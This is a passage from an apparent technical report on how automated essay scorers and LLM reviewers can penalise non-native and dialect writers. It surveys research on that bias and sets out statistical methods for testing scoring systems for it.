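The derivation covers models that predict past raters' decisions. Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that other models trained on records from biased people can behave differently. For example, a hiring manager might set a higher bar for one group. Applicants from that group would then get the job only if they were unusually good, often in ways that the manager noticed at interview but the records do not contain.

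If an employer trains a model to predict whom a manager hired, the model learns the manager's bias, and the more biased the manager, the more it penalises the group. But if the employer trains it to predict how well the people who were hired did their jobs, the effect reverses. The people hired from that group had to meet a higher standard, so they perform better than their applications suggest, and the model rates similar applicants more highly. The reversal disappears if the employer counts rejected applicants as having failed at the job, because the model is then partly predicting the manager's decisions again.

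Rambachan and Roth checked these results on records of New York police searches from 2008 to 2013. They removed some searches from the data to simulate different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the bias grew, a model trained to predict who had been searched put more African Americans in the top half of predicted risk, while a model trained to predict who was carrying contraband put fewer there.

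The reversal depends on an outcome that prejudice has not distorted, and writing rarely has one. An essay mark or a reviewer's rating is itself the human decision, so a model trained on it is in the first situation. A conference could instead train a model to predict how often its accepted papers are later cited, but readers who distrust non-native English may also cite papers written in it less often. The proof also assumes that the bias consists only of applying a different threshold to the group. Rambachan and Roth note that bias due to stereotypes, or to less accurate judgements of one group, could give different results.

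The admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London is an early example of software that copied human decisions. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, studied how he and his colleagues sorted written applications and wrote a program to do the same. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts that he hoped to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 the school had both the program and the assessors grade every application, and their grades agreed in 90 to 95% of cases. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening, which decided who got an interview.

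The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum, the program could penalise an applicant 15 points for a non-European name, and it penalised women three points on average. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, describes coming across the program in 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school. He asked the administrator using it to enter one applicant as a white man, and the score was 19, good enough for an interview. When the same applicant was entered as a non-white woman, the score was 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

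Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the commission's report was dated 25 February 1988 and the school accepted its findings (*St. George's medical school*, 1988). In *A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) write that up to 60 applicants a year, out of about 2,000, may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. They stress that the program added no new bias to the system.

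Surname and birthplace identified the group almost perfectly, so the program could reproduce nearly the whole penalty. The school took the program's high agreement with its assessors as evidence that it worked. A version without the deductions would have matched the assessors less closely, so anyone choosing by agreement would have kept the biased one. Comparison with other schools would not have exposed the problem either. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

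Lowry and Macpherson point out that the applicants would all have had good English, so language played little part in this case. The program was also simpler than a modern evaluator, since Collier could change two entries on a screen and see how the score changed. A model that reads only an essay has no entry for the writer's background.

### How much a text reveals about a first language

The share of a penalty that a model passes on depends on how well the text identifies the group. Researchers measure something close to this in native-language identification, the task of working out a writer's first language from a text in another language. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023) was the first study to try it with LLMs. With no training examples, GPT-4 named the right language for 91.7% of the test essays in TOEFL11, compared with 9% for random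 guessing among the 11 languages.

Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, inferred a writer's first language from a model's word probabilities rather than by asking the model for an answer. They placed each essay after a sentence such as "An English learner whose first language is Turkish wrote the following text" and calculated the probability the model assigned to each word, given that opening. They did this for each candidate language and chose the one whose log probabilities had the highest sum.

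The researchers first masked personal names, places, nationalities and non-English words. They then used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model that anyone can download, to identify each person's native language. With nine possible languages, it was correct for 96.0% of 900 TOEFL essays and 92.0% of 450 shorter essays from the Write & Improve learning website. With six possible languages, it was correct for 84.1% of transcripts of spoken English. The TOEFL essays may have been in the model's training data, but the other two collections were not public when Meta released it. Accuracy rose with the length of the text, often most steeply between 50 and 150 words, so a short cover letter may reveal a good deal. Computing for the whole study cost about $19.

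Correcting the grammar removes little of this information. In an earlier paper, *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) edited the same 450 Write & Improve essays to different degrees and asked GPT-4o to identify the writer's native language from each version.

| Version of the essay | Languages identified correctly |
|---|---|
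| Original | 88.9% |
| Human experts corrected only the errors | 85.1% |
| Software corrected only the errors | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini corrected the grammar, with freedom to rephrase | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o mini paraphrased the text | 28.7% |

In one essay, a Hindi speaker repeatedly opened sentences with "As we know" and used phrases such as "to live well in this world". These remained after the grammar correction, and GPT-4o still identified the writer's first language as Hindi until the paraphrase removed them. A grammar checker will therefore remove most of a writer's errors but leave most of the evidence of their first language.

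Even a full paraphrase may not make a text neutral. When GPT-4o was unsure about a paraphrased essay, it often guessed that the writer's first language was Spanish, while Qwen3.6-Plus tended to guess Chinese. Uluslu and colleagues suggest that the models associate generic learner English with the largest groups of learners in their training text. If the same associations affect scoring, polished writing from anywhere could receive part of a penalty learned against one of those groups.

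Researchers write better English than most learners, and journals edit their work, so an author's background is harder to detect in published papers. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,600 abstracts to tell apart eight groups of authors, including American, British, Chinese, Japanese and French. On 1,200 abstracts about language technology, their better model was right for 73% of those published up to 2015, 65% of those from 2016 to 2022 and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Random guessing would score 12.5%. The largest fall came before ChatGPT, around the time good machine translation became available.

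The decline was uneven. Chinese authors were about as easy to recognise in the latest period as in the first, while Japanese authors became much harder to recognise. Utami and Sasano had no record of authors' first languages, so they inferred them from names and institutions. Some of the accuracy may come from the topic, since an abstract about processing Japanese text is likely to have Japanese authors. But a model that learns from past reviews can also use the topic as a marker, so the derivation does not depend on whether the clue is in the grammar or the topic.

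Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested a simpler distinction on 5,592 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. They asked GPT-4o whether each writer was a native English speaker and let it answer "uncertain". It gave a definite answer for 97% to nearly 100% of the essays, depending on the topic. These answers were right 82% of the time on average, with a range of 75 to 87%.

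GPT-4o's overall accuracy shows little about how well it recognises non-native writers, because 90% of the pupils were native speakers. A program that always answered "native" would have been right more often than GPT-4o on five of the six topics. The exception was an essay on distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, 11 percentage points more than such a program. It would be more useful to know what share of non-native writers GPT-4o identified and what share of native writers it wrongly labelled non-native.

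A model's ability to identify a writer's first language when asked also doesn't show that it uses that information when scoring. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had identified them correctly, but this may be because writers whose English has more signs of another language are both easier to identify and harder to score. They also cite a 2024 study that fine-tuned XLNet, an older language model, to score essays. The researchers could then predict the writers' demographic group from the model's internal values, although they had trained it only to score. This is closer to what the derivation describes, since the information was present inside the scoring model.

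### Associations from general text

An evaluator can penalise a group without having seen any past scores from the organisation that uses it. An LLM learns by predicting the next word across a vast amount of writing. If people often describe texts that leave out articles such as "the" as careless or unprofessional, the model learns to associate those words with such texts. When the model rates an essay, the same association can affect the score.

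The best-known evidence comes from *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), which compared how language models responded to texts in African American English and Standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, chose the death penalty for them more often, although nobody had told the models the speakers' race. Larger models were no better. Training with human feedback reduced openly racist statements but left the hidden associations in place, which widened the gap between the two. A model's stated opinion of a group is therefore a poor guide to how it will score the group's writing.

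Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, repeated the comparison with 2,019 pairs of tweets that had the same meaning, one in each dialect. They had models including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 rate each tweet from 1 to 5 for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap in favour of Standard American English was larger when a model rated both versions together than when it rated them separately, though further tests on other versions of Llama did not consistently show this. Testing one text at a time could therefore underestimate the bias of evaluators that rank candidates by comparing them in pairs.

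Neither study covers second-language writers, but a study of Japanese does. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, used emails by learners whose first languages were English, Chinese, French, Korean or Spanish, and native speakers' rewrites with the same content. About 1,500 Japanese people rated one email each, and six LLMs rated 145 complete pairs. Both rated fluency, status (whether the writer seemed intelligent, competent and educated) and solidarity (whether the writer seemed approachable, trustworthy and considerate) on a five-point scale. The models had no examples of human ratings to copy.

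All six LLMs rated the learners lower on all three measures, as the Japanese raters had. The fluency penalty was 1.11 points for the human raters and 0.95 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The lower fluency ratings are probably accurate. The lower status ratings are more troubling, because writing in a second language is not a sign of low intelligence. GPT-5.4's status penalty was 0.62, slightly above the human raters' 0.57. The models' ratings also varied less than the human ratings, so GPT-5.4's status penalty exceeded the human one by more relative to the spread of scores.

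People penalised all the learners to a similar extent, with no significant differences between first languages. The LLMs distinguished between first languages in 17 of 18 combinations of model and measure. Orita and colleagues think the models pick up finer differences in the text than human readers do. If so, replacing human raters with an LLM could introduce differences between, say, Korean and French writers that the old decisions did not contain. Those differences might be partly accurate, since some groups of learners may have written better Japanese than others.

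Although the models gave lower status scores, their written comments mostly discussed the language and mentioned the writer's competence in at most 11% of cases. A checker who read only the comments would miss the penalty.

### Too few examples of a group

When a group is small, the model learns what good work looks like mainly from everyone else. Among native speakers, missing articles usually indicate haste, and a hasty essay is likely to have a weak argument. A model trained mostly on their essays will learn to associate missing articles with weak arguments. For a Korean pupil, whose language has no articles, the omission is a much weaker sign of a poor argument, but the model has too few Korean pupils' essays to learn this. Even if the raters were fair to every Korean pupil, the model would still score those pupils too low.

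In the essays that Yang and colleagues used, only 26 of the 875 writers on one topic, summer projects, were non-native speakers. Those 26 pupils presumably had several first languages, so a model trained on such a set would have at best a handful of examples from each, and few of them would be strong essays.

Shortages of training data do not always lower scores, however. Yang and colleagues cite a study of German pupils' essays in which researchers trained scoring models only on pupils with either higher or lower cognitive ability. The models were much less accurate for pupils unlike those in the training set, but their errors did not consistently favour or disadvantage those pupils. A small group may therefore get unreliable scores rather than low ones, which can be just as damaging for an individual pupil.

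### Predicting peer review from surface features

A model can sometimes match past decisions most easily by ignoring what they were meant to judge. Checco and colleagues tested how well a program could predict peer review results from superficial properties of a paper. They collected about 3,300 submissions, 1,018 of them from the 2018 meeting of WCNC, a wireless communications conference, and the rest from ICLR in 2018 and 2019. They trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from the words in each paper, readability measures based on factors such as sentence length, and layout features such as page count, file size and the ratio of text to images.

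For WCNC, the program correctly predicted whether a paper would be accepted for 74% of the papers it had not seen. Chance would give about 50%, because the conference accepted nearly half of its submissions. For ICLR, Checco and colleagues could find no useful link between the text and the final decision, so they predicted the reviewers' average score instead. They report a median error of 0.79 on a ten-point scale, with three-quarters of the errors below 1.2. Always guessing the typical score gave an average error of 0.96, so the program was only moderately better. Small errors are easy to achieve because reviewers seldom use the ends of the scale.

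The average squared error fell by about 36%, from 1.40 to 0.90. If the predictions were well calibrated, they would have had about 60% of the spread of the real scores, which is close to the ratio of one half in the worked example. A program like this one could therefore make selection more unequal if its inputs made members of a penalised group easy to identify.

The network's hundreds of thousands of weights could not be interpreted like those of a regression, so Checco and colleagues used a method called LIME. It makes many small changes to one paper, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. For one ICLR paper, long or unusual words raised the predicted score and the low page count lowered it. For another, the absence of the word "decoding" lowered the score, which the researchers attributed to the many papers on decoding at the conference. The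 same feature could raise one paper's score and lower another's, so no single list of weights would describe the whole program.

An early version of the program, with poorly chosen settings, treated certain first names as a good sign. The researchers had removed authors' names and affiliations that were added after acceptance, but names can occur elsewhere in a paper, such as the references or acknowledgements. They describe the result as overfitting, meaning that the program had learned chance patterns in its training papers. This is probably right, since a few successful authors could produce such a pattern in a dataset of this size. But first names are strongly associated with countries, and a larger dataset could make the same pattern look like a reliable rule.

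Checco and colleagues offer two explanations for the program's success. The first is that surface features are good indicators of quality, because authors who present their work badly tend to do other things badly too. In that case, a conference could reasonably use the program to reject weak papers before review, or to flag them for reviewers. The second is that typos, poor formatting or references to papers from less-represented regions give reviewers a bad first impression, which affects their judgement of the science. In that case, the program could warn authors to fix such problems before they submit, which the researchers think would especially help those whose first language is not English.

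The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true, for different papers or different features. A program that rejects papers makes sense only under the first explanation, and a conference would need other evidence for that explanation, such as reviewers' ratings of the same research written in different English. The warning to authors is safer because it does not decide anything, but it does not change reviewers' habits, and it adds work for the authors who already spend the most time on their English.

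Checco and colleagues describe machine learning as inherently conservative because it learns from the past. If research from a country improves, a program trained on older decisions may keep rejecting papers that resemble that country's earlier work. This could happen even if the earlier rejections were fair, so checking the old reviews for prejudice would not detect it. The researchers also worry about who made the old decisions. Editors have tended to choose reviewers from rich countries, and the United States supplied 32.9% of reviews but only 25.4% of published articles, according to a 2018 report they cite.

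Checco and colleagues add that such a program could affect even people who do not simply accept its score. If it flags typos or references to papers from certain regions as possible problems, reviewers may give those things more weight than they otherwise would, and their decisions may later become training data. The researchers also see a use for a program that imitates reviewers without replacing them. Because it has to reproduce their decisions, an editor can examine which features it relies on and find habits the reviewers had not noticed.

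## How to test a scoring system for bias against a language group

A tester can check an automated evaluator for bias in two ways. A matched comparison checks whether the software scores one language group lower than another when human raters judged the two groups equally good. It uses real writers and covers everything in their texts, but it depends on the human scores. A rewrite test compares the software's scores for two versions of one text that differ in style but not in content. It needs no human scores or information about the writers, but it covers only the features that the tester changes.

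The better test depends on what the score is meant to measure. On an English test, where errors should lower the score, a rewrite test that adds errors cannot show bias, so the evidence has to come mainly from the matched comparison. Rewrite tests are better suited to research review. For either test, the checker should choose the groups and decide what size of gap would matter before seeing any scores.

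### Choosing the groups

Groups should be based on first language wherever it has been recorded. *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) used the first languages that people reported when taking a test of spoken English. The researchers worked at ETS (Educational Testing Service), the American organisation behind the TOEFL. They selected 742 speakers of each of the six most common languages (Chinese, Korean, Japanese, Spanish, Arabic and German). All had taken one of two versions of the test that ETS used in every region. This matters because test providers sometimes use different versions in different countries for security, and a harder set of questions in Korea could look like bias against Korean speakers.

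Testing all non-native writers as a single group can hide errors that run in opposite directions. If the software scores German speakers 0.2 of a point too high and Japanese speakers 0.2 too low, the average error across both is zero. But testing each language separately raises the risk of false alarms. With 11 languages, each tested at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 43% chance of at least one false alarm when there is no bias. One remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0045 for each language. Another is to name two or three groups of particular concern in advance and treat the other results as leads to follow up.

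An organisation with no record of writers' first languages can ask for them in an optional questionnaire and keep the answers from both the raters and the software. Some groups will often be very small, as non-native writers were in the essays that Yang and colleagues used. They gave each of those writers more weight so that the native majority did not dominate the calculation, but an average based on a few dozen people remains uncertain even after weighting. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test that is more reliable with small samples. Empirical Bayesian methods generally estimate each group's gap partly from the gaps of the other groups, which makes an extreme result from a handful of essays less likely to mislead.

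### Deciding what size of gap matters

ETS has long used a set of thresholds from a framework that Williamson, Xi and Breyer published in 2012. For a language group, a gap of more than 0.1 standard deviations between software and human scores calls for further investigation. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the limits for all test-takers together:

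- The quadratic weighted kappa or correlation between software and human scores should be at least 0.70. Squaring 0.70 gives 0.49, so the software then accounts for about half of the variation in human scores.
- Agreement between software and a human should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans.
- The average software score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

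These figures are still current. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026), a study of a French language exam, restates all three. But they are conventions, and what they mean for applicants depends on the decision. Suppose a university admits the top fifth of applicants and the scores follow a bell curve. A penalty of 0.1 standard deviations, which is within the limit, would cut one group's admission rate from 20% to about 17%, so the group would lose more than an eighth of its places. An organisation making such decisions may want a stricter limit, while a teacher using software to comment on drafts could accept a looser one.

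The checker should calculate a 95% confidence interval for the gap and call the gap acceptable only if the whole interval lies inside the limit, because a result that is not statistically significant does not show that the gap is below the limit. Matching software scores with human scores removes much of the variation between writers, so the test needs fewer essays than a comparison of raw scores. If software and human scores correlate at 0.8, about 640 essays from each of two groups give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1, compared with 1,600 for raw scores.

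### Measuring the gap in a matched comparison

The test needs texts that were not used to train the software, each with a human score H, a software score M and the writer's first language. The error for each text is M − H, which is negative when the software scored the text lower than the human did. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of ETS's free software for testing scoring engines, defines most of the measures below. Yang and colleagues add the difference in mean absolute error.

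| Measure | Calculation | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference, for a group | Group average of (M in standard units − H in standard units) | The group ranks higher or lower under the software than under human raters |
| Overall score difference | Share of the variance in M − H that first language explains | The software scores some groups too high or too low on average |
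| Conditional score difference | The additional share it explains after allowing for H | People with the same human score get different software scores |
| Overall score accuracy | Share of the variance in (M − H)² that first language explains | The software makes larger errors for some groups |
| Difference in mean absolute error | Average size of the error in one group − average size in the other | The same, in points on the scoring scale |

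To put a score in standard units, the checker subtracts the average for everyone in the test set and divides by the standard deviation for everyone. For example, if Turkish speakers average 0.30 on human scores in these units and 0.15 on software scores, their standardised mean difference is −0.15, which exceeds ETS's limit for a group. For all test-takers together, the formula is simpler:

standardised mean difference = (average M − average H) ÷ standard deviation of H

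RSMTool changed its formula for groups in version 7 because the old one was too sensitive to how the scores were distributed. Figures from older studies may therefore not be comparable with newer ones.

The overall and conditional score differences come from two regressions:

overall: M − H = α + β × group + ε

conditional: M − H = α + β × group + γ × H + ε

In both regressions, β is how many points higher or lower the group scores than a reference group. The second regression also includes the human score, so its β compares people whom the raters scored equally. Published studies often report only the share of variance explained, which does not show which group scored higher. Anyone testing a system should also report β for every language.

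The measures of accuracy are necessary because errors can cancel out. If the software scores half of the Korean writers 0.5 too high and the other half 0.5 too low, their average error is zero, but their mean absolute error is 0.5. If the mean absolute error for everyone else is 0.2, Korean writers get less reliable scores, with a difference of 0.3. Yang and colleagues found a case like this on one of their essay topics, whether pupils need good grades to take part in extracurricular activities. Among writers whose language background GPT-4o had failed to identify, errors were on average 0.24 of a point larger for native speakers than for non-native speakers. Neither the overall nor the conditional difference was significant.

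Quadratic weighted kappa is less suitable for comparing groups. In RSMTool, the formula is

kappa = 2 × covariance of M and H ÷ [variance of M + variance of H + (average M − average H)²]

Kappa is lower for a group whose human scores are close together, even if the software's errors are the same size as for other groups. Suppose the errors are random with a variance of 0.2. In a group whose human scores have a variance of 1, kappa is 2 ÷ 2.2, or 0.91. In a group whose scores have a variance of 0.4, it is 0.8 ÷ 1.0, or 0.80. Someone comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that the software treats the second group worse.

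### Why the measures can disagree

Loukina and colleagues tested these measures on scorers whose fairness they already knew. They built one scorer by adding random noise to the human scores and fitting a regression to the result. It had no information about anyone's language, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.83. Even so, its standardised mean difference was −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, both beyond the limit of 0.1.

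The cause was the mix of scores in each group. On the test's scale of 1 to 4, German speakers averaged 3.35 and Japanese speakers 2.29. An imperfect scorer's predictions are closer to the middle of the scale than human scores are, which lowers the average of a group near the top and raises that of a group near the bottom. German speakers would still lose out if ETS switched to this scorer, because their average would fall to 3.16. But Loukina and colleagues point out that the developers would need to make the scorer more accurate at the ends of the scale, and that searching for some peculiarity of German speech would be a waste of effort.

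The researchers then drew a sample in which all six groups had the same mix of human scores, and the gaps fell below 0.02. Anyone with enough data can repeat this check, but this balanced sample contains almost no information about how the software scores weak speakers. So few German speakers had low scores that 80% of the sample had a score of 3 and only 1% had a score of 1.

Another scorer was designed to be unfair, using only the test-taker's home country and the country where they took the test. By the overall score difference, it looked fairer than a nearly perfect scorer, with first language explaining 0.2% of the variance in its errors compared with 1.2%. It gave every German speaker roughly the average score for German speakers, so its scores were accurate on average for the group but wrong for most individuals. The unfairness showed up in the conditional score difference, where first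 language explained 20.7% of the variance.

With ETS's real speech-scoring technology, the direction of a gap depended on the measure. German speakers' errors were 0.11 lower than Spanish speakers' overall, but 0.16 higher among people with the same human score. Japanese speakers had no significant gap overall, but a gap of −0.33 among people with the same human score. The overall figure combines the pull of scores towards the middle of the scale with any difference in how the software treats equally good speakers, and for Japanese speakers these two effects roughly cancelled out.

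Loukina and colleagues think no definition of fairness is more important than the others in principle, but they consider a scorer that fails the conditional measure unacceptable for a high-stakes international test. That measure is the closest to what people usually mean by bias. The overall difference is still worth reporting because it shows how a group's average score would change if software replaced human raters.

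### When the human scores are biased

All of these measures treat the human score as correct. If raters took half a point off every Korean speaker's essay and the software learned to do the same, every difference in the table would be zero, while a fair scorer would appear to favour Korean speakers by half a point. As at St George's, high agreement would hide the penalty, so testers have to check the raters for bias first.

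Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, lists stereotyping among the known errors of human raters. She recommends comparing both human and software scores with outside measures of the same skill. In an English exam, this could be a multiple-choice section, which no rater marks. If Korean speakers get lower essay marks than German speakers with the same multiple-choice score, the raters' marking should be checked for bias. The gap would not prove bias, because multiple-choice questions and essays test somewhat different skills, and some school systems may prepare pupils better for one than for the other. The experiments described earlier, in which new raters mark original and corrected versions of the same work, provide stronger evidence.

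### When score bands are too broad

Some datasets record only a score band, such as low, medium or high. If the top band runs from 4.0 to 5.0, one group in it may average 4.6 and another 4.2. A perfect scorer will then show a gap of 0.4 between the two groups, even though their essays are recorded in the same band. Groups that do better overall will usually have more of their top-band essays near the upper edge, so the false gap tends to favour them.

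This problem affects the TOEFL11 essays that Gayed used. His model scored in half points, but only three score bands are public for these essays. The best solution is to obtain the original scores. If they no longer exist, raters can re-mark a sample from each group on the full scale to show how much of the gap comes from the width of the bands.

### When the human scores are noisy

Even exact human scores contain chance errors, and these errors also create false gaps. Suppose two groups have average scores of 3.0 and 3.6, and the checker compares people from both with a human score of 3.5. In the first group, 3.5 is well above average, so more of those people got it through a generous rater. In the second group it is slightly below average, so more of them were unlucky. The expected true score, meaning the average that a very large number of raters would give, is

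expected true score = reliability × human score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Reliability is the share of the variance in human scores that reflects real differences between people. If it is 0.8, and two groups have average human scores of 3.0 and 3.6, then people with a human score of 3.5 have an expected true score of 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 3.40 in the first group and 0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 3.52 in the second. A perfect scorer would therefore show a gap of 0.12 between them and would appear biased against the group with the lower average.

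The same formula casts doubt on some of the gaps in ETS's speech scores. Two human raters correlated at 0.66 there, which can serve as a rough estimate of reliability. A scorer that always found the true score would then show the following gaps compared with Spanish speakers:

| First language | Average human score | Gap expected from noise alone | Conditional gap found |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | +0.15 | +0.16 |
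| Chinese | 2.60 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Korean | 2.63 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | −0.21 | −0.33 |

Noise in the human scores could therefore explain nearly all of the gaps for German, Chinese and Korean speakers. It would explain about two-thirds of the gap for Japanese speakers, and the developers should investigate the remaining 0.12. The calculation is approximate because a real scorer does not find the true score exactly and reliability may vary between groups. But an unadjusted conditional gap is poor evidence of bias when the groups have very different averages.

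Collecting more human ratings of each text reduces the problem. Averaging two independent ratings instead of using one raises reliability from 0.8 to 0.89 and cuts the false gap in the first example from 0.12 to 0.07. Averaging nine would cut it to under 0.02. Every test provider ought to have a collection like that of Wilkens and colleagues, which contains 961 French essays with at least nine raters each.

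Where only some essays have a second rating, the second rater can serve as a control. The checker matches people on the first rater's score and compares how the second rater and the software scored them. If the second rater's scores and the software's both differ by 0.12 between the groups, the software's gap is no worse than the human's. Extra ratings reduce noise but do not remove bias, because the second rater may share the first one's prejudices.

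Double ratings also make it possible to measure accuracy against the true score instead of a single rater's opinion. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) does this:

PRMSE = 1 − average squared error in predicting the true score ÷ variance of the true score

PRMSE is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a scorer that does no better than giving everyone the average score. Casabianca and colleagues report a test question on which kappa was 0.86 and the standardised mean difference was 0.01, both well within the limits, but PRMSE was only 0.25. A team that looked only at the usual figures would have approved a scorer that predicted true scores poorly. In 2023, PRMSE had no widely accepted minimum.

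### Tracing a gap to its source

A gap that remains after these checks still needs an explanation, because it may not be bias. *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an English comprehension test, on which people whose first language uses the Roman alphabet have a legitimate advantage.

For a scorer based on counted features, they recommend comparing each feature among people with the same human score. If Hindi speakers have a lower grammar count than others at every score level, the software may be treating some feature of Indian English as an error. Bias can also come from something the software leaves out. The speech scorer that Loukina and colleagues tested measured pronunciation, fluency, grammar and vocabulary but not content. A group of speakers with strong content and weak pronunciation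 would lose marks even if every feature were fair.

Because an LLM has no list of features to compare, the tester can instead change one feature of a text at a time and see whether the score changes. The rewrite test is based on this idea.

### Making two versions of the same text

The tester first has to produce versions that differ only in style. Asking an LLM to write like a non-native speaker may produce a caricature or alter the content. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu and colleagues instead rewrote conference papers using instructions based on linguistic research on vocabulary, sentence variety and common academic phrases. They also had the same LLM write both versions. Comparing a rewritten text with the author's original would mix the effect of style with any effect of LLM rewriting, including some models' known preference for text from their own model family.

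Their non-native version contained no grammatical errors, so it tests for a preference between two correct styles. To find out whether software penalises missing articles, the tester has to remove about as many articles as real authors leave out.

The next step is to check that the two versions have the same content. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used three automatic checks, each with a maximum score of 1. The first converted the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compared these passage by passage, because comparing long documents whole can exaggerate their similarity. The second compared words and word pairs to see whether the technical terms had been kept. The third, AlignScore, estimates whether the facts in one text agree with those in the other. The native and non-native versions scored at least 0.99 on the first two checks, and 0.96 and 0.98 on AlignScore.

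Scores this high are reassuring about the text as a whole, but they would barely change if a rewrite dropped one "not" from a long paper. The tester should also check that every number, equation and citation matches exactly, and have someone who knows the subject read a sample of pairs. Confirming that the style did change is just as important. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did so with a measure of vocabulary range, which was 63.9 for the native versions and 58.0 for the non-native ones.

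### Measuring the software's own randomness

An LLM can give the same text a different score each time, so the tester should score some unchanged texts repeatedly before comparing two versions. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each LLM review 10 papers 10 times. On a scale of 1 to 10, the standard deviation of the scores for one paper was 0.48 for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

When someone scores two texts once each, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score, because both scores vary randomly. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.75 points, so a one-point gap between two versions of a paper means very little. Averaging 10 scores for each version would reduce that standard deviation to 0.55 points.

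Many LLMs have a temperature setting that controls randomness, and setting it to zero makes the scores largely repeatable. The scores can still depend on small differences in the wording of the text or the instructions. Yang and colleagues therefore ran each experiment five times with differently worded instructions and averaged the essay scores. The tester should use the organisation's usual settings. If the software normally scores texts one at a time, the test should do the same, since the research on African American English suggests that some models show more bias when they compare two versions side by side.

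### The sign test and the number of pairs

A sign test is the simplest way to decide whether the software tends to score one style higher. The tester counts how many pairs the native version won and how many the non-native version won, ignoring ties. If the software were unbiased between the styles, each version would have an equal chance of scoring higher in each remaining pair.

Suppose 12 essays each have a native and a non-native version. The native version wins nine pairs, the non-native version wins one, and two pairs tie. Leaving out the ties, we can treat the other ten pairs as coin tosses, which have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Ten of these have exactly nine heads and one has ten, so 11 outcomes are at least as extreme as the result. Doubling this to allow for a preference in the other direction gives 22 ÷ 1,024, or a p-value of 0.02. With eight wins to two, the p-value would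 be 0.11, which is too high to draw a conclusion.

The sign test ignores the size of each difference, so a loss of half a point counts the same as a loss of three. The tester should also report the average difference, with a confidence interval, and the number of ties. A nine-to-one split means something very different with 490 ties than with two.

The number of pairs needed depends on how strong a preference the tester wants to be able to find. For an 80% chance of detecting it, a rule of thumb is

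untied pairs needed ≈ 2 ÷ (p − 0.5)²

where p is the share of untied pairs that the native version would win in the long run. The formula gives 32 untied pairs for a preference of 75 to 25, 200 for 60 to 40 and 800 for 55 to 45. Ties increase the total. If 60% of pairs are ties, finding a preference of 60 to 40 requires 500 texts. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used 504 papers, and ties made up between 29% and 69% of their comparisons of native and non-native versions, depending on the LLM.

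### Checking that the test can find bias

When a rewrite test finds no preference, the software may be fair, or the two versions may have been too similar to trigger its bias. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked for the second possibility by deliberately biasing three LLMs. They told the models to place substantial weight on linguistic style and ran the test again on 126 papers. The native version then won 6.8 times as often as the non-native one with GPT-5.5, 4.3 times as often with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 times as often with Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three results were statistically significant, so the rewrites differed enough for a strong bias to show.

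The test might still miss a weak bias, because an instruction to care about style probably has a larger effect than anything a model picks up by accident. A more demanding check uses penalties of known size. The tester subtracts 0.1 from the real score of every non-native version and repeats the analysis, then does the same with 0.2 and 0.3. The smallest penalty the analysis reliably finds is the smallest bias the test can rule out. This checks only the statistics, so it works best alongside the biased reviewers, which also check the rewriting.

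The same approach works for a matched comparison. Loukina and colleagues used a scorer based only on people's countries to test whether a measure detects bias, and their language-blind scorer showed that a measure can also flag bias where there is none. A checker should try both kinds of scorer on the organisation's own data before trusting any measure.

### Counting decision flips

Average gaps are hard to interpret for people who make decisions. A decision flip is a case in which two versions of the same work fall on opposite sides of the accept or reject line, so it shows directly when style would have changed the outcome. The tester should report flips in each direction as a share of all pairs:

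flips favouring native style = pairs in which only the native version passes ÷ all pairs

flips favouring non-native style = pairs in which only the non-native version passes ÷ all pairs

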